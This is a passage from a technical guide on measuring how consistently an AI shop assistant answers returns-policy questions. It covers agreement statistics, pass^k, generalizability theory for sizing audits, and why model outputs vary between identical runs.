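Gwet's *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) introduced AC1 as a more stable alternative for data like Case A. AC1 assumes that raters guess on only some items, that each guess is a fair coin toss, and that lopsided answers indicate little guessing. With two possible verdicts and a share π of "yes", the estimated probability that at least one rater is guessing is 4π(1 − π). The raters agree by luck in half of those cases, so expected agreement is 2π(1 − π). In Case A that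 is 0.1128, and AC1 is 0.8072/0.8872 = 0.91.

That 0.1128 is 1 minus the 0.8872 used for kappa. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, conclude that AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, so for a given raw agreement it rises as answers become more lopsided, while kappa falls. In their strongest example, two raters each answer "yes" 90% of the time and disagree as often as those rates allow, yet AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. By the same calculation, two sessions that each said "yes" to a random 94% of the questions would score 0.87 on AC1, only slightly below the 0.91 in Case A.

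AC1 also depends on the number of codes in the codebook, K, which appears in its formula. In Case B, adding the codes "depends" and "declined to answer" would raise AC1 from 0.84 to 0.90, even though no answer would receive either code.

Real data can be as lopsided as Case A. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one criterion in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.41 and AC1 was 0.85 on the same answers, and both figures imply raw agreement of about 88%. When data are extremely lopsided, alpha can be negative even if nothing is wrong with the ratings. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored the behaviour of language models day by day. Alpha was negative for four models that never left the lowest stage of one scale, although these were among the models the raters agreed on most.

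### Whether chance correction suits questions with one right answer

Critics of kappa can point out that a returns policy determines how many answers should be "yes". If the rule allows a refund in 47 of the auditor's 50 questions, two sessions that both apply it will agree on all 47 because of the rule rather than by chance. Kappa still counts much of that agreement as what unrelated sessions would produce. An auditor can therefore lower kappa by adding 40 more questions with the answer "yes", even if the assistant hasn't changed.

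*Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) provides the best experimental evidence for this complaint, because the researchers knew the right answers. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars online, and the researchers used these ratings to build 384 sessions of 100 paired judgements. Raw agreement predicted true reliability best, with an r² of 0.84, followed by AC1 at 0.72. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both had an r² of only 0.31. When the researchers changed the mix of answers from even to 99-to-1, true reliability stayed near 0.55, but average kappa dropped from 0.37 to 0.04.

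Their definition of true reliability doesn't fully suit language models. They estimated lucky agreement as twice the number of pairs in which both raters were wrong, because two people who guess between the two longest bars and agree will be right half the time. But two channels with the same outdated returns rule also agree on wrong answers, without guessing. The experiment supports the case against kappa for people making hard perceptual judgements, but it is weaker evidence about software with shared instructions.

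Vach and Gerke defend kappa's correction for chance agreement because high agreement is easier to reach when nearly all answers are the same, and they think a sensible measure has to reflect this. An assistant that answered "yes" to everything would have perfect raw agreement while ignoring the policy. Kappa at least shows whether two sessions give the less common answer to the same questions, and in Case A they mostly don't.

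Recent studies of language models handle this problem differently. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits Cohen's kappa for deliberately skewed data and reports raw agreement, AC1 and PABAK. PABAK sets expected agreement at 0.5 and would be 0.84 in both cases above. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) keeps alpha and kappa but adds raw agreement to help separate real inconsistency from the effect of a dominant verdict. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, argue that no correction is right for every purpose. They advise choosing one in advance rather than picking whichever gives the most favourable result.

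For fixed policy questions, raw agreement should be the main figure, because customers are affected by whether their verdicts match and not by how that agreement compares with chance. Kappa or alpha is worth adding to flag cases like Case A. Auditors can avoid most of this problem because they write the questions. A set in which half the right verdicts are "refund" and half are "no refund" will look much more like Case B. If real customers ask mainly about full-price goods, the auditor can estimate what they experience by weighting each question by how often it comes up.

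### The conventional labels

Many papers describe kappa values in words using a scale from Landis and Koch (1977): 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and above 0.80 "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these ranges were arbitrary. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* gives a different version by Altman (1991), in which a kappa of 0.15 is "poor" rather than "slight" and 0.70 is "good" rather than "substantial". It adds that what counts as good agreement depends on the use.

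On the Landis and Koch scale, Case A is "fair" and Case B is "almost perfect", although the two sessions disagree on four of the 50 questions in each case. Applying the labels to AC1 makes both cases "almost perfect", but Vach and Gerke reject this practice because the scale was never meant for AC1. Even where kappa works well, the labels are too generous for a shop. With an even mix of yes and no answers, "almost perfect" starts at about 90% raw agreement, so about one pair of customers in ten gets conflicting answers. It would be better to report that rate without the label.

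### Fees and other amounts

Some policy questions have a number as their answer, such as the fee for returning a sofa. Counting exact matches would treat quotes of $24 and $25 as no closer than $24 and $250. The intraclass correlation (ICC) instead measures how much of the variation in the quotes comes from differences between questions, as opposed to differences between runs of the same question. For k runs per question, the simplest version is

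ICC = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

where W is the average variance among runs of the same question and B is k times the variance of the question averages.

Suppose three fee questions, run twice each, produce quotes of $4 and $6, $10 and $10, and $24 and $26. Then W is 1.33, B is 216.67, and the ICC is 0.99. If the shop's fees cover a narrower range, and the quotes are $3 and $5, $5 and $5, and $5 and $7, the gaps between runs are the same and W is still 1.33, but B is only 2 and the ICC falls to 0.20. This is the same prevalence problem, but with amounts instead of verdicts. An auditor should therefore report the typical gap in dollars next to the ICC. Comparisons between channels should use the absolute-agreement version of the ICC, which counts it as disagreement if the phone line always quotes $2 more than the website.

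Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, apply the ICC to AI agents' results and argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too. That rule could mislead the shop, because as an assistant approaches a perfect score on every question, the differences between questions shrink, and the ICC can fall even though the service is getting better.

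### Measures that use the right answer

None of the statistics so far uses the returns rule. By checking each run against the rule, the auditor can mark it correct or incorrect and measure how reliably the assistant gets a question right.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over questions, where p is the share of a question's runs that succeed. If a yes/no question gets three yes answers in five runs, p is 0.6 or 0.4, depending on which answer is correct, and the score is 0.04 either way. Four yes answers in five runs give a score of 0.36. The formula comes from dividing the variance p(1 − p) by its largest possible value, 0.25, and subtracting the result from 1.

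Calculating outcome consistency requires knowing the right answer, but the score does not measure accuracy. An assistant that fails every time has p = 0 and scores a perfect 1. The score also tends to be too high when there are few runs. An assistant that succeeds at random half the time should score near zero, but with five runs per question it will average 0.20. And since all failures count as the same outcome, an assistant that alternates between two different wrong verdicts is scored as perfectly consistent.

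Pass^k (read "pass to the k") is the probability that k independent runs of the same question are all correct. Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, a system for checking contracts against company policies, credit it to Yao and colleagues (2024). If c of n runs were correct, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With four correct runs out of five and k = 2, there are ten possible pairs, six of which contain only correct runs, so pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the success rate would give 0.64, which is slightly too high on average because it allows the same run to count twice.

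The following table applies these measures to five runs of one yes/no question.

| Correct runs out of 5 | Raw agreement | Flip rate | Outcome consistency | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

An assistant that always promises a refund on the sale jacket belongs in the bottom row. It has perfect agreement, no flips and perfect outcome consistency, but its pass^2 is zero because every answer is wrong.

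For a whole audit, the auditor calculates pass^k for each question and then averages the results. Raising the overall accuracy to the power k usually gives the wrong answer. Suppose one assistant is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the rest, while another has a 50% chance of being right on each question. Both are 50% accurate, but pass^10 is 50% for the first and 0.1% for the second. A large drop from pass^1, which is ordinary accuracy, to pass^10 therefore suggests that errors vary between runs, while a small drop suggests that the same errors repeat.

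### What to report

A short set of figures covers most needs:

- the number of questions and of runs per question, with the count of each verdict
- raw agreement, separately for identical reruns and for comparisons between wordings, sessions or channels, plus the agreement on each verdict
- alpha, or another chance-corrected statistic chosen before the audit, without a verbal label
- accuracy and pass^k, with k stated
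- a 95% interval for each of these statistics

Confidence intervals have to account for the fact that answers to the same question are related. Fifty questions with 20 runs each produce 1,000 answers but cover only 50 questions, and a different 50 might have given a different result. A bootstrap that resamples whole questions accounts for this. The auditor draws 50 questions at random from the original 50, allowing repeats and keeping all the answers to each question together, then recalculates the statistic. After repeating this 1,000 times or more, the auditor takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

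Zapf and colleagues found that a bootstrap that resamples whole items worked well for both Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha. Krippendorff's own proposed bootstrap, which resamples pairs of values, produced 95% intervals that typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Intervals from the standard formula for Fleiss' kappa also missed the true value too often. In *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, Gwet shows that the usual variance formula is invalid for calculating confidence intervals, although several software packages include it.

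In Case A, resampling gives an interval of 84% to 98% for raw agreement. Kappa is much less certain because it depends heavily on the one question both sessions answered "no". That question is missing from about 36% of the resamples (0.98⁵⁰), and without it kappa is zero, negative or undefined. The interval for kappa therefore extends below zero, and 50 questions of this kind can't show whether the sessions agree on refusals.

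The bootstrap fails when the sessions agree on every question, because every resample then shows perfect agreement and the interval has no width. Perfect agreement on 50 questions still leaves an upper confidence limit of about 6% on the disagreement rate, the same as the limit on the error rate of a coder who makes no errors in 50 replies.

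## Splitting the variation by source and sizing an audit

Even if the shop knows that a third of the answer pairs for the jacket question disagree, it doesn't know which fix to try. An auditor can calculate raw agreement separately for reruns, wordings and channels, but the figures overlap because two answers to different wordings also come from different runs. The auditor can use generalizability theory to separate these sources of variation and to predict how precise an audit of a given size will be.

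### Generalizability theory

The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out generalizability theory in a 1972 book on behavioural measurement. A student's essay mark, for example, depends partly on the student and partly on the topic and the marker. Older test theory puts everything except the student into one error term, whereas generalizability theory estimates a separate variance component for each source and each combination of sources.

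This works best with a crossed design, in which every student writes on every topic and every marker reads every essay. If each marker read only one topic, nobody could tell a harsh marker from a hard topic. For the shop, this means asking every question in every combination of wording, session type and channel, and repeating each combination. With 50 questions, three wordings, two session types, three channels and five runs, that makes 4,500 answers.

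A generalizability study, or G-study, estimates the components from such data. A decision study, or D-study, then estimates the error of other designs by dividing each component by the number of things the design averages over. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, uses an invented writing test in which the variance among students is 0.25. The largest source of error, at 0.15, is that students do better on some topics than on others. With three topics and two markers, the error variance of a student's average mark is 0.12. One topic and six markers would also produce six marks per student, but by the same formula the error variance would be 0.24, because extra markers don't reduce the error from the choice of topic.

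The result also depends on whether the topics are random or fixed. A source is random if its levels stand for a larger set, and fixed if they are the only ones of interest. A statistical model with both kinds of source is called a mixed model. In Brennan's example, real differences between students make up 68% of the variance in average marks if the topics are random and 86% if they are fixed. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, a tutorial by Huebner, Skar and Huang on grading school essays, counts a source as fixed if a repeat of the study would use the same levels again. By that test, the shop's channels are fixed, since the next audit will cover the same website, app and phone line. Wordings are random, since the next customers will use new ones.

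### A model for the shop

Score each answer 1 if its verdict is correct and 0 if not. For a given question, wording, channel and run,

score = μ + Q + W + C + QW + QC + WC + QWC + run

where μ is the overall accuracy and every other term is a departure from what the terms before it predict. The letters stand for question, wording and channel.

| Term | What a large component means | Example |
|---|---|---|
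| Q | Some questions are harder than others | Sale goods cause more errors than full-price goods |
| W | One style of asking lowers accuracy on all questions | Long stories do worse than short questions |
| C | One channel is worse overall (level noise) | The phone line makes more errors than the website chat |
| QW | A style causes errors only on certain questions | "I'd like to return this" gets a false "refund" for the sale jacket but not for other goods |
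| QC | One channel fails on certain questions (stable pattern noise) | The app has an old copy of the sale rule |
| WC | One channel handles a certain style badly | The phone line cuts off long sentences |
| QWC | The error needs a particular question, style and channel | The app gets the jacket wrong only when the customer says "return" |
| Run | Identical submissions get different verdicts (occasion noise) | The website chat is wrong one time in ten |

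The W component is meaningful only if the wordings are styles, such as a blunt question or a polite request, that the auditor can apply to every question. If each question has its own unrelated paraphrases, wordings are nested within questions, and W and QW merge into one component. Adding sessions as a fourth source raises the number of components from 7 to 15, not counting runs.

Separating QWC variation from run variation requires repeated runs of each combination. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analysed 14,400 automated essay scores but had only one score per combination, so it could not separate its highest-order interaction from random error.

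This kind of breakdown can rule out a remedy before anyone tries it. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate maths lessons from transcripts, using several prompting methods, and compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in error. Much of the error was common to all the models, so a school that switched to another model would mostly get the same mistakes.

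### The jacket question in three wordings

Suppose the website chat answers correctly with probability 0.95 for each of two wordings of the jacket question and 0.35 for a third, and customers use the three equally often. Its average accuracy is 0.75, so the total variance of a single score is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875.

The wording component is the variance of the three probabilities around their average, (0.20² + 0.20² + 0.40²)/3 = 0.08. The run component is the average of p(1 − p) over the wordings, (0.0475 + 0.0475 + 0.2275)/3 = 0.1075. The total is 0.1875, and wording accounts for 43% of it. Voting over repeated answers would shrink the run component, but it would make the third wording wrong even more often.

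Suppose an auditor has 12 calls to estimate accuracy over all the ways customers might phrase this question, and that the variance components for that larger set are 0.08 between wordings and 0.1075 between runs of the same wording. With w wordings and r runs of each, the variance of the estimate is 0.08/w + 0.1075/(wr), and the standard error is its square root.

| Design | Part due to wording | Part due to runs | Standard error |
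|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording × 12 runs | 0.080 | 0.009 | 0.30 |
| 3 wordings × 4 runs | 0.027 | 0.009 | 0.19 |
| 12 wordings × 1 run | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.125 |

Every row uses the same number of answers, but the first design has more than twice the standard error of the last. Running the single wording 1,200 times would only reduce its standard error from 0.30 to 0.28. The auditor could not detect this problem from the single-wording data. Someone who happened to pick a good wording would probably see 11 or 12 correct answers out of 12, and might report about 95% accuracy for an assistant that is right 75% of the time.

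In a real audit, the auditor doesn't know the probabilities and has to estimate the components from counts. Suppose a pilot with three wordings and four runs of each gives 4, 4 and 1 correct answers. The usual method starts with the mean square between wordings, which is 4 × (0.25² + 0.25² + 0.50²)/2 = 0.75, and the mean square within wordings, which is 0.083 and is also the estimate of the run component. Run noise inflates the mean square between wordings, so to estimate the wording component the auditor subtracts that noise and divides by the four runs: (0.75 − 0.083)/4 = 0.17. This is about twice the 0.08 above, which is not unusual for 12 calls.

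If the counts had been 4, 3 and 3, the estimate would have been (0.083 − 0.167)/4 = −0.02. A variance can't be negative, so analysts usually replace such estimates with zero, as *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* did. Such a zero means the pilot was too small to detect an effect, and there may still be one. With the three probabilities above, about 13% of pilots of this size would give an estimate of zero or below for the wording component, even though one wording fails most of the time.

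### Sizing an audit of many questions

For one channel and a list of questions, the projected variance of the average score is

Q/n(q) + W/n(w) + QW/(n(q) × n(w)) + run/(n(q) × n(w) × n(r))

where n(q), n(w) and n(r) are the numbers of questions, wordings and runs. Suppose a pilot gives components of 0.03 for questions, 0.002 for wordings, 0.03 for their interaction and 0.05 for runs, which would fit an accuracy of about 87%. The shop can afford 600 calls.

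| Questions × wordings × runs | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 20 × 3 × 10 | 5.2 points |
| 50 × 4 × 3 | 3.7 points |
| 100 × 6 × 1 | 2.8 points |

The question term belongs in the formula only if the test questions are a sample of what customers might ask. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions. If the 50 questions in the middle row cover everything the shop wants to know about, the question term drops out and the standard error falls from 3.7 to 2.7 points.

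The last design gives the best average but can't separate run noise from the interaction between question and wording. An auditor who wants a good average and a way to separate the two can repeat a random subset of the combinations, perhaps one in five, and run the rest once.

Some audits have a different aim, such as finding out which wordings are bad. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, gives a rule for choosing the number of repeats in that case. The auditor runs each prompt about ten times in a pilot, estimates the variance between prompts and the variance within them, and then uses

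runs per prompt = 4 × variance within / variance between

With that many runs per prompt, 80% of the variance in the prompts' averages reflects real differences between prompts. For the jacket question, the rule gives 4 × 0.1075/0.08 = 5.4, which rounds up to six runs per wording.

The protocol's first version recommended fixed numbers of runs, such as 5 to 7 for exploratory work and 15 to 20 for rigorous work. Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that they came from synthetic data. The real data, which cover the brands a model recommends, support no single number. For 250 different questions, one run each was enough to reach 80%. For five versions of one question about gifts, the best estimate was 56 runs, with a lower limit of 19 and no upper limit. The number of runs needed to reach 80% depends, like the intraclass correlation, on how much the questions differ from each other.

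The rule did better than the fixed numbers. In three datasets from other research teams, 37 of its 39 reliability predictions matched the results of longer series of runs. But none of those datasets concerned policy questions, and the protocol is part of a commercial product from a company Żatuchin is affiliated with.

Comparing two conditions takes more runs than ranking many prompts. In Żatuchin's simulations of a single model and prompt, the main test detected a large difference only 15% to 19% of the time with five runs per condition. Reaching 80% took 15 to 25 runs.

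Rare contradictions need a separate calculation. If each run has a 10% chance of a wrong verdict, the chance of seeing none in 30 runs is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Thirty runs without a wrong verdict therefore rule out only error rates above about 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. When no verdict is wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a wrong verdict. This limit applies only to the wording and channel tested.

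### Total evaluation error

The fullest application of the theory to language models is by Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Messing's framework, "total evaluation error", has terms for items (the things being scored), prompt variants, temperature and models, plus five two-way interactions, leftover error and reruns. When the models are judges, and leaving out temperature, the projected variance of an average score is

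item/N + prompt/V + judge/M + item×prompt/(NV) + item×judge/(NM) + prompt×judge/(VM) + leftover/(NVM) + rerun/(NVMR)

for N items, V prompts, M judges and R reruns. R appears only in the last term, so reruns can't reduce any of the others.

Messing first applied this to AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, the non-profit that funded the work. Three judge models rated 141 answers from four chatbots as safe or unsafe. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Another 20.8% came from differences between answers within a hazard category, 16.7% from the judges' disagreements about particular answers, and 12.4% from differences in how the prompt's wording affected each judge. The wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%.

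This experiment doesn't show how much customers' wordings matter, because the prompt here is the instruction to the judge, and the text to be judged never changed. The percentages also describe the average score, whereas a customer sees a single answer with all of its run noise. Rerun noise was a large component of single ratings but contributed under 0.5% to the variance of the average, because it largely cancelled out over so many ratings.

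MMLU is a multiple-choice test with an answer key, so there was no judge. Differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance, and everything involving the prompt made up 2.7%. Messing had excluded a fifth prompt that didn't ask for a letter answer, because many responses to it were cut off. Including that prompt and counting the cut-off responses as wrong would raise the prompt share to 70%. An auditor's decision about which wordings are equivalent, or what to do with unusable replies, can therefore matter more than anything else in the analysis.

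The usual standard error covers only the sampling of items. In the safety test and in a test on political ideology, it was 53% to 70% smaller than the full standard error, so the real uncertainty was about two to three times what an ordinary report would give. More data makes the problem worse, because the interval narrows around the result for one judge and one prompt. One experiment used data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Once the sample reached 2,000 matches, nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

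Error bars based on reruns alone can be even narrower. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command line, these error bars did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing also included variation from the choice of tasks and the software around the model, the error bars overlapped for all 16 pairs.

Better allocation helped in each test:

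- **Safety ratings:** Three prompts and three judges cut the projected standard error by 49% compared with one of each, at nine times the cost. Running every combination cost 120 times as much and gained only another 5%. With no increase in budget, trading some items for more judges cut it by 9%.
- **MMLU:** Asking each question three times in one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the guided design, which used up the available questions before adding prompts. At larger budgets, the guided design also had about half the error of a design that asked each question once in a single prompt.
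- **Chatbot Arena:** Averaging over three judges and five prompts raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated answers on a five-point scale.

All of these tests were in English, and none involved a written policy. The finding about the automatic coder is the most relevant to the shop, because a single judge can distort every result in the same direction.

Rotating several judges over the replies reduces that risk. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error from using K of the available judges shrinks only as K grows, however many questions or answers there are, and vanishes when all the judges take part equally. The paper ranks five models on 80 conversations, with five judge calls per conversation. In simulated repeats, a single judge disagreed with the full panel about the top model 51% of the time, but rotating the judges cut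 this to 20% with the same number of calls. Rotation can't remove errors that all the judges share. For the same reason that using every judge removes the error from choosing judges, an audit that covers all three channels has no sampling error from the choice of channel.

### Reruns compared with rewordings

Auditors often have to choose between more reruns and more wordings. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured the spread from each on 150 tasks in which a model must call the right software function with the right arguments. They ran each task ten times at temperature zero, then five times in each of four variants with the same meaning. Between 0.7% and 2.7% of tasks changed outcome at least once across the ten reruns. Rewording produced 11 to 58 times as much spread as rerunning.

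That ratio is far too high because it compares two different scales. The rerun figure is the spread of differences in the whole benchmark score, where most of the noise averages out over 150 tasks, while the rewording figure is the spread of differences on individual tasks. With the per-task rerun figures from the paper's appendix, the ratios are about 1, 1.7 and 4.5. Each task is either right or wrong, so squaring a per-task spread gives approximately the share of tasks on which two answers have different outcomes.

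| Model | Two reruns differ | Two variants differ |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Rewording clearly adds variation for two of the models but adds no visible variation for Llama 3.3 70B. The variants were also milder than anything a customer would produce. One removed extra spaces, and others added labels or a generic instruction. Average accuracy barely changed between variants, even where the outcomes of individual tasks did. In the shop's model, this would be a small W and a larger QW, and an auditor who compared only the average score of each wording would miss the QW.

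### Where the model fits poorly

The additive model suits marks and prices better than yes/no scores. It uses a single run variance for all wordings, although in the jacket question the run variance is 0.0475 for each good wording and 0.2275 for the bad one. It can also predict an accuracy above 100%. Keller and colleagues recommend considering a generalized linear mixed model, which adds effects on the log-odds scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), and converts the total back into a probability. On that scale the three wordings are at 2.9, 2.9 and −0.6. When Messing re-analysed MMLU this way, the prompt share of the variation rose from 2.7% to 6.1%, though questions remained by far the largest source.

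Such a model can still separate variation between questions from variation within them. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, describes two reasoning tasks on which the tested models averaged about 83%. On questions about a small table of penguins, results were more consistent from run to run but differed more between questions. On questions about logical fallacies, results varied more from run to run but less between questions. A shop that finds the first pattern should look for specific gaps in its assistant's instructions, while one that finds the second has a more general problem with unstable answers.

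In either kind of statistical model, a factor with few levels gives an imprecise estimate of variation. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested whether differences in safety between five language models would persist under other benchmarks and other scaffolds (the software that wraps a model). The generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Three channels would give an even less precise estimate of how much channels in general vary. The shop doesn't need that estimate and can instead report each channel's accuracy and the differences between channels.

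The assumption about wordings is harder to avoid. The theory treats them as a random sample, which Brennan admits is "seldom if ever literally true". An auditor who writes 12 paraphrases will produce tidy sentences that state every fact, and the resulting standard error will apply only to sentences like those. The results also depend on how often customers use each wording. If only 5% of customers used the bad wording of the jacket question, accuracy would be 92% instead of 75%, and the wording component would fall from 0.08 to 0.017, even if the assistant stayed the same. Drawing wordings at random from real customer messages deals with both problems, provided the auditor first checks that each message states the same facts.

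## Experiments that repeat an identical question

The simplest way to measure run noise is to submit the same text many times, each time in a new session. In one experiment at temperature zero, a model gave both possible verdicts on half of 500 legal questions. In another, three models answered 993 certification questions five times each, and no total score moved by more than 1.6 points under the same prompt. These results are compatible because the studies used different kinds of questions, and the first result is about changes in individual answers while the second is about changes in total scores.

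### Deliberate sampling

Above temperature zero, a model's random picks come from a program that turns a starting number, the seed, into a long series of random-looking numbers. The same seed always gives the same series. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI agents vary, explains that sampling is therefore repeatable if the model, input, seed and arithmetic all stay the same. Of these, a customer using a website chat controls only part of the input.

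Small chances of sampling a less likely token add up over a long answer. If the chance is 1% for each token, 63% of 100-token answers will contain at least one. Most of these changes will be harmless, such as "sorry" in place of "unfortunately", but replacing "no" with "yes" changes the verdict.

Researchers often set the temperature to zero to remove this cause, but this isn't possible with some newer models. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that users can't set GPT-5's temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, documents that the setting has no effect on Claude Opus 4.7. A shop using one of these models therefore can't match the conditions of experiments run at temperature zero.

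### Rounding and server load

Even at temperature zero, a model's scores can change slightly between runs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round as they add, and the total can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a more extreme example, in which a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

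A common explanation for why answers to an identical question vary is that a graphics chip's many cores work at the same time and may finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines argues that this is not the cause when a language model writes an answer. A chip that repeated the same large matrix multiplication 1,000 times got exactly the same result every time.

The main cause is the batch size, which is the number of requests the server processes together. The software splits up the additions differently for small and large batches. When many people are using the service, the jacket question is processed in a larger batch, so the additions that produce the model's scores happen in a different order. The server would give the same output if it received the same set of requests again, but customers can't control what other people ask.

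At temperature zero, tiny rounding differences can change the answer only if the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. Rounding won't reverse the order of "Unfortunately" and "Yes" if the first is nine times as likely, but it might if they are at 50.01% and 49.99%, and the rest of the answer will then follow from the new opening. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found such reversals at the points where two answers to the same question diverged. Near-ties were common in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

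The format a computer uses to store numbers has a similar effect. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), the small model TinyLlama always repeated its text exactly when rerun in one 16-bit format, but only 41% of its outputs matched those from another 16-bit format. If the shop's app and website ran the same model in different formats, each could repeat its own answers exactly and still give different answers from the other. Rerunning questions on only one of them would not reveal the difference.

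### Different texts, same answer

Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. The most common answer appeared 78 times, so fewer than 8% of pairs of answers matched word for word. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

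Queens is part of New York City, so an auditor coding the city of birth would record the same verdict 1,000 times, even though the texts differed. The test doesn't show whether the later sentences agreed in substance, because the company compared only the wording. When it changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 texts were identical, but the software ran more slowly.

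In an older experiment, *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) measured separately how much the text and the answers varied. They gave five models eight sets of multiple-choice questions, ten times each, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. The table shows four of GPT-4o's results from tests with a few solved examples in the prompt.

| Task | Same text in all 10 runs | Same answer in all 10 runs | Correct in all 10 runs |
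|---|---|---|---|
| Putting three objects in order | 36.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Finding a humorous edit of a film or band name | 0% | 95.2% | 88.4% |
| Professional accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| College mathematics | 0% | 50.0% | 44.0% |

The last column is the observed pass^10. Accounting is the closest of the four to a returns policy because of its rules. GPT-4o's median accuracy in accounting was 74.5%, but it answered only 57.8% of the questions correctly all ten times. It gave the same wrong answer all ten times to about 9% of the questions.

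Atil and colleagues warn that their program for extracting answers relied on many hard-coded rules, so some of the variation may come from errors in extraction. The five models they tested are also old now. Still, the study's findings fit the later explanation of why answers vary, because Llama-3-8B gave identical results when the researchers ran it on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations.

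### Stable totals and unstable answers

*Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues, 2026) used questions fairly similar to fixed policy questions. Scrum is a method for organising software teams, and its official guide is a short rulebook. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 answered all 993 questions five times under each of three prompts, with default settings. The standard deviation of total accuracy between runs was only 0.1 to 0.6 points.

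Totals vary so little partly because changes on different questions cancel out. Suppose an assistant has a 10% chance of a wrong verdict on each of 1,000 yes/no questions, independently of its other answers. The standard deviation of its total accuracy across runs is √(0.1 × 0.9/1,000), or 0.95 percentage points. But two customers asking the same question get conflicting verdicts 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

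The same calculation can be reversed to estimate how often answers switch between right and wrong from one run to the next. If questions change independently, a standard deviation of 0.1 points over 993 questions means that about 0.2% of them switch. GPT-5 mini had the highest standard deviation in the study, 0.583 points, which means about 7%. These estimates are rough because five runs are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely. Vilar and colleagues did not report how often answers to single questions changed, so their results can't rule out a noticeable amount of run noise for GPT-5 mini.

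Other studies counted the changes between runs. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements three times. Its overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed for ten of the requirements. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models on 6,596 wordings of school maths problems, with the models set to always choose the most likely token. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the outcomes changed, about equally often from right to wrong and from wrong to right, so accuracy did not shift systematically.

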